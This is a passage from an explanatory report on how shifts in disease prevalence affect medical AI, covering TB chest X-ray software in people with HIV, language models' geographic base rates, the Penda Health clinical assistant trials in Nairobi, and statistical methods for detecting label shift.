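| With tuberculosis | 56 (9%) | 36 (9%) | 41 (22%) |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 86% | 95% |
| Specificity | 71% | 71% | 49% |
| PPV | 23% | 22% | 34% |
| PPV expected if only prevalence differed from the "No HIV" group | 23% | 23% | 46% |

In people with low CD4 counts, the software caught nearly every case but wrongly flagged half of those without tuberculosis. Flagged people in this group were still more likely to have tuberculosis than flagged people in the other groups, because the disease was more common, but much less likely than a correction for prevalence would predict. Only two of the 74 unflagged people with low counts had tuberculosis, compared with 58 of 170 unflagged patients in Maputo.

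Some of the extra false alarms may have come from differences between the study sites rather than from HIV. Three-quarters of the people with low counts were from the Lesotho site, which used a different X-ray machine and where 23% of participants were miners. Specificity was 61% there, compared with 77% in South Africa. That mix of sites alone would give a specificity of about 65%, so location does not seem to explain the whole fall to 49% among people with low counts.

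### Why the studies disagree

The thresholds account for part of the contrast. If HIV brings the scores of people with and without tuberculosis closer together, the overlap causes mostly false alarms at a low threshold and mostly missed cases at a high one. Bosman and colleagues chose their threshold of 27 out of 100 from their own data, to catch about 90% of cases. The Maputo clinic used a default threshold that was too high to catch most of its cases.

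An older study from Lusaka, Zambia, fits this explanation. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Using a Computer Aided Diagnosis Program* (Muyoyeta, Maduskar and colleagues, 2014) tested an early version of CAD4TB on 350 patients with a cough. At the threshold used, it flagged 83% of patients, including everyone with a positive Xpert result, so HIV could hardly have affected sensitivity. Specificity was 18% in people with HIV and 29% in people without it. The developers had trained this version on X-rays from Lusaka and Cape Town, so training on local images did not remove the difference.

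The definition of tuberculosis also differed. A study that relies on sputum finds people who can cough up enough bacteria for a test, and their lungs are more likely to look abnormal. Bosman and colleagues also excluded anyone who was seriously ill. The Maputo clinic counted every diagnosis, including those that no laboratory had confirmed. This difference may matter less than it seems, because CAD4TB's AUC in Lesotho and South Africa fell only from 0.87 to 0.86 when Bosman and colleagues added clinical diagnoses. But that comparison included all participants, most of whom did not have advanced HIV disease.

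Studies that record only whether a person has HIV can miss an effect confined to people with weak immune systems. Combining Bosman and colleagues' two HIV groups gives a specificity of 65%, not far below the 71% in people without HIV, and hides the 49% in one of the groups. Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference in CAD4TB's performance by HIV status, but most of their participants with HIV were on treatment. Even the Maputo group had a mix of CD4 counts. The median was 211, partly because many patients qualified through Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer linked to HIV, and the researchers did not break down the results by count.

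Qin and colleagues reported that AUCs were generally lower in people with HIV, but the difference was not significant for any of the 12 products. Their sample included only 65 people with both HIV and tuberculosis, and they had no CD4 counts. The sample also left out anyone whose tuberculosis caused neither symptoms nor visible shadows on X-ray, as can happen with HIV.

A larger analysis, *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test* (Tavaziva, Harris and colleagues, 2022), did find a loss of sensitivity. It combined individual records of 3,727 people from several studies. According to Cuéllar-Nevárez and colleagues' summary, CAD4TB and qXR were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, after adjustment for other differences, while Lunit showed no significant drop. Qin and colleagues could easily have missed a gap of that size with 65 cases.

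Qin and colleagues suggest that newer software may work better in people with HIV. This could partly explain why CAD4TB performed significantly worse in that group in the Lusaka study and in Philipsen, Sánchez and colleagues (2015), *Automated chest-radiography as a triage for Xpert testing in resource-constrained settings* (388 people), but not in more recent work. However, Bosman and colleagues found low specificity with version 7, which suggests that any improvement does not extend to everyone.

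There may also be a limit to what any reader can get from these X-rays. *Evaluation of the 2007 WHO guideline to diagnose smear negative tuberculosis* covers patients at an Ethiopian hospital who had HIV and whose sputum showed no bacteria under a microscope. Chest X-rays identified 53% of those with a positive culture, a share similar to qXR's in Maputo. The figure is imprecise because it is based on about 15 cases.

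### Using HIV status alongside the score

Tavaziva and colleagues conclude that programmes need to set separate thresholds for people with and without HIV, using data from their own patients. Findings from Lesotho and South Africa suggest that it would be better to set thresholds by CD4 count, since results for people with HIV and higher counts were much the same as for people without HIV. Bosman and colleagues measured the count with a rapid test, so some clinics could do the same. But separate thresholds only trade missed cases against false alarms, and in Worodria and colleagues' seven-country comparison they did not equalise accuracy between people with and without HIV.

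A clinic can use HIV status instead of the score to decide who gets the better sputum test. *Implementation Research to Inform the Use of Xpert MTB/RIF* (Muyoyeta, Moyo and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches at two Lusaka clinics. One clinic gave Xpert to people with abnormal CAD4TB scores and examined everyone else's sputum under a microscope. The other gave Xpert to people with HIV or unknown HIV status, and microscopy to people without HIV.

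Microscopy found tuberculosis in 0.3% of people with normal scores at the first clinic and in 11% of people without HIV at the second. HIV status alone was therefore a poor way to decide who could skip Xpert. But the 0.3% is probably too low, because microscopy misses many cases, especially in people with HIV. The clinics also served different populations, so this was not a controlled comparison of the two methods.

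### Adding a urine test

Urine tests can detect lipoarabinomannan (LAM), a component of the tuberculosis bacterium's cell wall, without needing sputum or visible lung damage. Cuéllar-Nevárez and colleagues report that the version WHO recommends has a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 91% in adults with HIV and symptoms. It detects 52% of cases among inpatients and 29% among outpatients. It is more sensitive in people with very low CD4 counts, who are among the patients whose X-rays are hardest to interpret.

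If a LAM test and the software made mistakes independently, flagging anyone positive on either would raise sensitivity in Maputo from 50% to about 65%, based on LAM's sensitivity in outpatients. Specificity would fall from 92% to about 84%. The actual gain in sensitivity could be larger or smaller, depending on how often the two tests miss the same people.

*Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults* (Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of combined X-ray and urine testing in 415 adults with HIV who were admitted to the Zomba hospital for any reason. On randomly chosen days, new patients received usual care plus an X-ray scored by CAD4TB and two LAM tests, the recommended Determine and the newer SILVAMP. On other days, new patients received usual care alone, in which doctors could order X-rays, Xpert or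 Determine.

Doctors started tuberculosis treatment in 22.2% of patients in the enhanced group and 11.5% in the usual-care group. The software probably contributed little to the increase. Half of the patients it scored reached the threshold of 60, and only seven Xpert tests in the trial were positive. Burke and colleagues attribute most of the extra treatment to wider use of Determine, which 97% of the enhanced group and 38% of the usual-care group received.

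Some of that treatment may have been unnecessary. Determine was positive in 29 of 201 patients, SILVAMP in nine, and both in only three. Cuéllar-Nevárez and colleagues give Determine a specificity of 95% in adults not selected by symptoms, which would mean up to ten false positives among 201 patients.

Within 56 days, 26.1% of the group with the extra tests and 25.0% of the group without them had died, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths. The evidence that LAM testing saves lives comes from trials that did not use the software. In one trial among inpatients with HIV, 21% of those assigned to LAM testing died within eight weeks, compared with 25% of the others.

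## Do language models assume the disease rates of rich countries?

TB X-ray software gives an image the same score in Kenya as in Norway. But a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works from a written description of the patient, called a prompt, and any detail in the prompt can change its answer, including the name of a city. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, warn that most of the models' training data come from high-income health systems, so the models may be poorly calibrated to patterns of disease in poorer countries.

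There is little direct evidence on whether language models use rich countries' disease rates by default. In the studies so far, older models' outputs did not match real disease rates, and naming a different country sometimes changed a diagnosis in ways that had little to do with that country's disease rates.

### Where a language model's base rates come from

A language model is a neural network that learns from its training text how probable each next word is. If descriptions of fever and cough in that text lead to "influenza" more often than to "tuberculosis", the model will tend to favour influenza after a similar description. This tendency works like a base rate, but it comes from how often people write about a disease, not how often patients have it. For example, doctors publish case reports about rare diseases because they are rare, but rarely write about ordinary colds.

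Word frequencies seem to affect how well language models perform. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models perform better on clinical jargon that appears more often in training text. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a much simpler program that ranks diagnoses by how often they appear alongside the patient's findings in two large text collections. According to the paper's subtitle, such a program can match a language model. This suggests that word counts can be very useful for diagnosis, though it does not prove that language models diagnose by counting words.

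*MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model working alone with a system that leaves the diagnosis to a separate program based on Bayes' rule. In a test of 49 diseases, the language model did much worse on the rarest third, while the Bayesian program did about equally well on common and rare diseases. The paper attributes the difference partly to the training text, where some diseases appear far more often than others. But a doctor who correctly considers rare diseases unlikely will also miss more of them, so this result alone does not show that the language model's base rates are wrong.

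These base rates are also hard to correct. The developers of an X-ray model can count the sick patients in its training data, and a hospital with different prevalence can use that count to adjust the model's probabilities. A language model has no such count and no stored prevalence figure to edit. The base rates implied by its answers depend on billions of weights and vary with the wording of the prompt. A clinic can instead put local facts in the prompt, use software that looks up local guidelines and adds them, or train the model further on local cases.

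### Fever and cough in Nairobi and Oslo

Suppose an adult has had a fever and a cough for three weeks. In this example, where all figures are invented, 5% of such patients have tuberculosis at a clinic in Nairobi and 0.1% have it at a clinic in Oslo. This patient has also lost weight and has night sweats, which together multiply the odds of tuberculosis by six in either city.

| What the prompt says about location | Chance of tuberculosis before the extra symptoms | Chance after them |
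|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, and the model uses the clinic's true rate | 5% | 24% |
| Oslo, and the model uses the clinic's true rate | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Nothing, and the model's training text implies 1% | 1% | 5.7% |

Without a location, the model has to give both patients the same answer. Its estimate of 5.7% is about a quarter of the true chance in Nairobi and nearly ten times the true chance in Oslo. If the model used Oslo's rate by default, it would estimate the Nairobi patient's chance of tuberculosis at 0.6% instead of 24%, and a doctor who relied on the lower figure might not order a sputum test.

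Stating the location helps only if the model changes the probability in the right direction and by about the right amount.

### Comparing models with real disease rates

The best-known comparison of language models with real disease rates covers groups of Americans, not countries. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a large collection of English text used to train language models. It then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences stating that a disease was common in a particular group. For 15 of the diseases, the study could compare the models' rankings of the groups with rankings from US health surveys.

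Kendall's tau measured how closely the models' rankings matched the real ones. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was close to zero for models trained only on The Pile. It ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05, for a wider set of models that included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Further training on medical text or human feedback changed some of the rankings but did not bring them closer to the real ones.

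Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the test. In one of its ten sentence templates, patients with a disease are "usually" from a given group. Most Americans with a disease may be white even if Indigenous Americans have it at a higher rate, because there are many more white Americans. So a model's output could be right about who most of the patients are and still not match a ranking by prevalence.

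*Cross-Care* also gives only partial support to the idea that models copy the frequencies in their training text. The models trained on The Pile usually matched its word counts more closely than real prevalence, especially for gender. But the racial group they ranked first was often not the one ranked first by those counts. Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

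### Moving the patient to another country

Google researchers studied the effect of location using questions about tropical and infectious diseases (TRINDs). The questions describe 52 invented patients, using places where each disease is common and local risk factors such as sleeping without a mosquito net (*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, 2024). In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024), Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues then removed or changed parts of these descriptions.

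Gemini Ultra, a Google model now well out of date, named the right disease 46.8% of the time from symptoms alone and 61.5% of the time when the description also included age, gender, location and risk factors. When the researchers changed the location to San Francisco, accuracy generally fell. It fell least when the prompt also included all the symptoms and risk factors.

That fall may be reasonable. A fever is less likely to be malaria in San Francisco than where malaria is common, so a model that used location properly should suggest malaria less often there. The researchers still counted the original disease as the right answer. Every patient in the set has a tropical or infectious disease, so the test cannot show whether a model suggests these diseases too often.

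Gemini was more accurate on new versions of the cases when it was given the original questions and answers as examples. Those examples also showed which diseases to choose from, so the improvement may not mean that a prompt can supply missing knowledge of local diseases.

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger set of questions for testing models on African healthcare. According to *KGARevion* (2024), it has 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. The questions span 32 medical specialties, so a model's overall score is weak evidence of the disease rates it assumes.

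In a more recent study, *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) used the records of 284 people in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early chronic kidney disease. They gave two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nine facts about each person, such as age group and history of diabetes, and asked whether the person had the disease. Both models were right about 156 people, including 65 with the disease. The researchers then repeated the test on those 156 people for each of 25 other countries, changing only the country in the prompt.

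Qwen3 still identified all 65 people with kidney disease when the prompt named India or the United States. It identified only 51 when the prompt named Afghanistan, and 50 when it named Norway or Iceland. These changes did not follow real disease rates. Kidney disease is relatively common in Tonga and much less common in Italy, yet Qwen3 found fewer of the 65 cases when the prompt named Tonga than when it named Italy. The changes did not follow national wealth either, since Norway and Afghanistan had almost the same effect.

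Mistral's answers hardly changed except, oddly, when the United Arab Emirates was in the prompt. It then diagnosed kidney disease in 20 of the 91 people who didn't have it.

Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had classified correctly when they were described as Bangladeshi. Changing the country could therefore add errors but not correct any, which may exaggerate the harm. This selection does not explain why Qwen3 gave different results for the same people in Tonga and Italy. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may handle location better.

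### Language as a clue to location

A model may respond to clues about location even when the prompt does not name a place. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with prompts in six languages describing a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong ran each version 30 times and recorded how often the model recommended going to an emergency room.

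| Language of the prompt | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. When Wong had the Japanese prompt translated into English, the emergency rate rose from 0% to 37%, so poor understanding of the symptoms is an unlikely explanation. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 7%, and placing them in Mumbai cut it to 0%.

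Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the prompt's language and then follows that country's medical customs, so English prompts get American advice. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model assumes a rich country by default, but it concerns where to seek care, not how likely a disease is. A model could recommend different care in Tokyo and New York while estimating the same chance of a brain tumour in both.

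The explanation is also incomplete. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating that the patient was in the United States should have produced similar rates in all six languages, but they ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. The study tested one model on one set of symptoms, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other symptoms, such as a fever and a cough.

Still, if Wong is right, a doctor in Oslo who writes in Norwegian may get advice suited to Norway without naming the city, while a doctor in Nairobi who writes in English may get advice suited to the United States. Wong recommends stating the patient's location, which is an easy precaution.

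### Supplying local facts to a clinic's assistant

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its AI assistant more local information than a place name. The assistant, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a problem. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda tailored the tool to local epidemiology, Kenyan guidelines and its own care protocols. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and its prompt included facts about Penda and a summary of relevant guidelines. Staff also adjusted the tool so that it would not ask for tests the clinics did not have.

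Guidelines given to a model can cover when to test for a disease without including how common it is. A clinic could also give the model a figure, for example that 5% of its adults with a long-lasting fever and cough have tuberculosis. The location tests above supplied place names rather than such figures, so they do not show whether a model would use a figure correctly. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests one way to check, by scoring how well a model revises its diagnosis as new evidence arrives, including whether it takes base rates into account.

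Penda's notes also suggest that a model may need to know more than the patient's country. When patients came to these Nairobi clinics with a cough or diarrhoea, clinicians sometimes recorded that they had not travelled to a malaria zone. Recent travel therefore affects how seriously the clinicians consider malaria. A model that knew only that the patient was in Kenya might overestimate the chance of malaria in someone who had never left Nairobi.

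### Two studies in Nairobi

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The main diagnosis was probably wrong in 23.2% of visits with the tool and 26.5% of visits without it.

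These figures measure the combined effect of the tool, its local information, and the training and encouragement that Penda gave its staff. No group of clinicians used the same tool without the local information, so the study cannot show how much that information helped. The fall in errors could have come entirely from reminders to ask more questions or record vital signs.

The ratings are also uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether there was a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Only 29 of the 108 physicians were from Kenya. The others knew the visits took place there, but they may have misjudged which diseases were likely. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

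Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of version 2.0 of the tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with treatment failure as the main outcome. The tool again used GPT-4o, with a prompt designed to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

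A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the recorded diagnoses appropriate more often in the group with the tool. This is better evidence that the advice suited local practice, but an appropriate diagnosis depends on much more than disease rates.

The trial's count of malaria prescriptions was its closest measure of how well the tool handled a local disease. In the group with the tool, clinicians prescribed malaria drugs to 30 patients, six of whom had tested negative or had not been tested. In the other group, they prescribed them to 29 patients, including seven who had tested negative or had not been tested. With so few cases, the trial could have missed even a large increase or decrease in mistaken prescriptions caused by the tool.

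Agweyu and colleagues have published the full prompt and plan to release anonymised notes and the tool's responses. Researchers could then run the same cases with and without local disease rates in the prompt, which neither study did.

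## How can a hospital notice and measure the shift before diagnoses are confirmed?

A hospital needs to know the prevalence among its own patients before it can adjust an X-ray model's scores or tell a chatbot how common tuberculosis is. It could calculate prevalence from confirmed diagnoses, but growing tuberculosis bacteria from sputum takes weeks, and patients the AI doesn't flag usually go home without a confirmatory test. The AI's outputs are available for every patient on the day of the visit. Several methods use these outputs to estimate prevalence or detect a change in it, but they rely on assumptions that the hospital cannot confirm from the outputs alone.

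### Counting flags

The simplest thing to count is the share of patients whom the tool flags. If q is that share and π is prevalence, then

q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first part of the sum is the flagged patients who have the disease, and the second part is the false alarms. Solving for prevalence gives

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Suppose the hypothetical tool from the first section, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, flags 35% of a hospital's patients. The estimated prevalence is 0.05 / 0.60, or 8.3%.

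Now suppose that many of the hospital's patients have old lung scars, which lower the tool's specificity there to 65%. If its sensitivity is still 90%, the same 35% flag rate implies a prevalence of zero, and every flag would be a false alarm. More disease and more false alarms both raise the flag rate, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell which has happened.

The sepsis model discussed earlier shows how large the error can be. Its published accuracy at the University of Michigan implies that it flagged about 19% of encounters there. Someone who assumed that its specificity was 96%, as at MetroHealth, instead of Michigan's 83% would have calculated that 26% of Michigan's encounters involved sepsis, when 4.1% did.

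Occasionally the equation gives an impossible prevalence. A tool with 70% specificity should flag at least 30% of any group, even if nobody in it is ill. If it flags 25%, the estimated prevalence is −8.3%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that no prevalence could produce this flag rate with that sensitivity and specificity, so the accuracy figures probably do not apply to these patients. In a small group, chance could also explain the result. A plausible estimate does not prove that the accuracy figures are right, since 8.3% and zero are both possible prevalences.

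Even with the right accuracy figures, the estimate is imprecise, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies the sampling error in the flag rate. If the hospital had counted flags among 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 8.3% would run from about 3% to 13%, even if it knew the tool's accuracy exactly.

Uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity widens the interval further. Edwards and colleagues apply the method to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Using a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% from another study, they estimate that 2.4% had HIV. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the other study tested only 32 people without HIV, too few to measure specificity well.

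### Several diseases at once

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the same reasoning to the many models that choose between more than two diagnoses. In its hypothetical example, a hospital installs a pneumonia model when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. By January the model diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients, and the hospital wants to know the real rate.

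Black-box shift estimation begins at the training hospital. The developers run the finished model on patients with known diagnoses who were not part of its training. They use a table called a confusion matrix to record how often the model gives each answer for each disease. The new hospital then counts the model's answers for its own patients, without knowing their diagnoses. In this invented example, the first three rows come from the training hospital and the last row from the new one.

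| | Model answers "tuberculosis" | Model answers "pneumonia" | Model answers "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with tuberculosis | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Patients with neither | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| All patients at the new hospital | 21.5% | 17% | 61.5% |

Each column gives one equation. For "tuberculosis", 80% of the tuberculosis patients, 20% of the pneumonia patients and 5% of the others must add up to 21.5% of all patients. The only mix that satisfies all three equations is 20% with tuberculosis, 10% with pneumonia and 70% with neither. Counting the model's answers directly would have put pneumonia at 17%, because the model misclassifies some tuberculosis patients and some healthy people as pneumonia patients.

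The method is called "black box" because it needs only the model's answers. It works even if the model is biased or poorly calibrated, but it makes three assumptions. The shift must be a pure prior shift, so that the percentages in the first three rows also hold at the new hospital. Every disease at the new hospital must have appeared in the training data. The equations must also have a single solution, which they don't if, for example, the model gives the same mix of answers for tuberculosis as for pneumonia.

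Lipton and colleagues suggest remedies for two problems with the equations. If the model cannot separate two diseases, the hospital can merge them and estimate their combined prevalence. If the model never picks a disease as its top choice because the disease was rare in training, the hospital can average the model's probabilities instead of counting its top choices. The better the model separates the diseases, the fewer patients the method needs.

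No such remedy exists for a disease missing from the training data, such as tuberculosis, which some of the X-ray labels described earlier omit. The equations divide those patients among the model's other answers, and the resulting percentages can look reasonable.

### Using the probabilities themselves

Counting answers discards information, because a patient with a 51% chance of tuberculosis counts the same as one with a 99% chance. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities instead. Their method applies a general statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

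1. Take a guess at the new prevalence and use Bayes' rule to adjust every patient's probability to it.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities. The average becomes the next guess.

The initial guess is the prevalence in the training data, and the two steps repeat until the guess stops changing.

In the lung shadow example from the first section, a model trained where half the patients had tuberculosis gives patients with the shadow a 75% chance of having the disease and patients without it a 12.5% chance. At a clinic where the true prevalence is 10%, 36% of patients have the shadow. The model's unadjusted probabilities average 35% there, so the prevalence estimate falls from 50% to 35% in the first round. Adjusting every patient's probability to a prevalence of 35% lowers the average to 27%. The next two rounds give 22% and 19%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%.

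Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method, which statisticians were already using, on three small medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 100 neural networks on equal numbers of patients from two classes, then removed patients from the test data until the rarer class made up 20% of it. The table gives the average estimates.

| Dataset | True share of the rarer class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
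|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

EM came closer on two of the three. Both methods improved greatly on the training figure of 50%, but an error of 5 or 11 percentage points would matter to a clinic deciding how many confirmatory tests to buy. The networks also used only six to nine measurements per patient, and the researchers created the shift themselves, so the assumption of pure prior shift held by design.

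*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that later comparisons have generally favoured EM, provided developers first calibrate the model carefully. EM needs the right probability for every disease, not just the most likely one, and uncalibrated neural networks are often overconfident. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with a weaker calibration requirement. It beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects, but they did not test it on medical data.

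A hospital that bought its software may not be able to use either the confusion matrix method or expectation-maximization (EM). The confusion matrix comes from patients with known diagnoses, whose data the developer may not share. EM needs calibrated probabilities and the training prevalence, but TB X-ray software often gives scores that are not probabilities.

### Has anything changed?

A hospital that only wants to know whether this month's patients differ from those used to validate the tool can run a two-sample test. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both groups came from the same population.

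The model's scores for the original and new patients are the easiest thing to compare. For each possible score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each group at or below it. If 60% of the original patients scored 0.4 or less but only 45% of the new ones did, the gap at 0.4 is 15 percentage points. The test uses the largest such gap. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under pure prior shift, the mix of answers from a suitable model changes if and only if prevalence does. But many other things can also change the scores, so a positive result is a reason to investigate and does not establish that prevalence has changed.

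Comparing the images themselves is harder. An X-ray contains millions of pixels, and *Failing Loudly* (2018) warns that standard tests become much worse at detecting differences when each patient's data contain so many numbers. The paper therefore examines ways to compress the data before testing. A neural network called an encoder can reduce each image to a short list of numbers, known as features, that summarise its appearance.

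One way to compare two sets of features is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a formula that rates the similarity of any two images, from near 0 for very different features to 1 for identical ones. The squared MMD is then

average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the two groups come from the same population, images should be as similar between the groups as within them, and the result should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. To test whether a result this large could arise by chance, a computer pools the images, divides them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation many times. A real difference should produce a larger result than nearly all the random divisions.

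### More disease or a different scanner?

Neither test identifies what has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues combined them into a two-stage procedure for distinguishing prior shift, covariate shift and a mixture of both. They count scanner changes as covariate shift, although, as explained earlier, these do not always meet the strict definition.

The researchers tested the method on public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The X-ray models looked for pneumonia, the retinal model looked for diabetic retinopathy, and the mammography model sorted breast density into four classes. The researchers created prior shift by changing the proportions of the classes, and the other shifts by changing the proportion of women or the mix of scanners or source datasets.

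The first stage looks for any change by comparing both the model's outputs and the features, because each method detects shifts that the other often misses. In mammography, with 250 examinations of four images each, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while comparing features detected at least 80%, as long as the encoder had some training. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Comparing outputs was significantly better for detecting changes in prevalence (prior shift), where comparing features detected fewer than half of the changes even with 1,000 images.

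A hospital that watched only its flag rate could easily miss the arrival of a new scanner. Sometimes this would do no harm, because the difference between the old and new scanners may not affect the model's output. But a new scanner could also cause both more false alarms and more missed cases, leaving the flag rate about the same while accuracy fell.

Results also depended on the encoder, and the best encoders had been trained on images without labels. Training an encoder to recognise pneumonia does little to make it record details irrelevant to pneumonia, and those details may be what distinguishes one scanner from another. Encoders trained without labels on ordinary photographs worked about as well as those trained on medical images, so a hospital would not have to build its own.

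If the first stage finds a difference, the second stage tries to identify the cause:

1. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, with a method related to EM.
2. Resample the original validation images so that they have this prevalence.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
4. If the difference remains, something about the images has changed. Compare the outputs as well. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that prevalence has changed too. Otherwise, attribute the shift to the images alone.

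The procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. For scanner and site shifts, it was right more than 80% of the time in every scenario with 500 images (250 examinations in mammography), and 89% on average. It was less accurate when shifts were mixed, averaging 85% with 1,000 images, but only 77% for chest X-rays in which both the scanner and the prevalence had changed. In the later conference version, Roschewitz and colleagues report 75% for mixed shifts with 500 images.

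These results are encouraging for a method that needs no new diagnoses, but many of the simulated changes were large. In one chest X-ray scenario, pneumonia rose from 4% of patients to 20%. Detecting smaller changes required more images. When nothing had changed, the first stage still raised a false alarm in about 5% of tests, so a hospital that ran it every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

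The more serious limitation is that none of the simulations changed how the disease looked, for example by making it milder or more advanced. The researchers drew all the sick patients in each experiment from the same collections. Suppose tuberculosis patients at a new hospital have fainter shadows, as may have happened when CAD4TB moved from Dhaka to South Africa. Their scores would fall, and so would the estimated prevalence. If the remaining difference in the images was too subtle to detect, the procedure would report a fall in prevalence when the tool was missing more cases. If the procedure did detect the difference, it would report a change in the images, and the hospital might waste time checking its X-ray machine.

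Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patients. They suggest also tracking patient information such as age and sex. A log of scanner models and software updates would provide more clues with little extra work.

### A diagnosis that one hospital does not use

Prevalence estimates can also fail because two hospitals use different lists of diagnoses. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, studied this with a model that sorts breast tumours into subtypes by gene activity. The model learned six subtypes from one group of patients. The researchers then applied it to 987 patients from another collection, whose labels followed a standard with only five subtypes, leaving out claudin-low.

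No patient in the second group had the claudin-low label, so the correct estimate of its frequency was zero, but EM estimated 7.5%. In a third group of 266 patients, which used the same five labels, it estimated 7.2%. The method could not detect that the new standard excluded the subtype, because the model's outputs looked much as they would if a few patients had it.

Liu and colleagues also tried two methods designed to discover which subtype was missing. Neither worked reliably, but the researchers do not claim that the task is impossible. They advise taking the list of possible labels from the hospital's documentation and specifying which ones the estimation method should exclude.

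The 7.5% estimate is wrong as a prediction of how often the new hospital will record claudin-low tumours, because its standard has no such label. The estimate may still be biologically correct, since the standard assigns these tumours to other subtypes and some of the patients might have been labelled claudin-low under the original one. A lung model could have the same problem if one hospital records "tuberculosis" and another records only "lung infection".

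### Monitoring in Toronto

Hospital data change for many reasons besides disease. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes in prevalence, new treatment guidelines and replacement laboratory equipment as causes of failed predictions.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitoring system on real changes in hospital data, using the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitoring system used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the model's outputs for different groups of patients, without needing data on who had died. To track changes over time, the researchers repeated the comparison daily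 on the most recent 14 days of data.

| Change | Did the system detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly at younger ages |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals | Yes |
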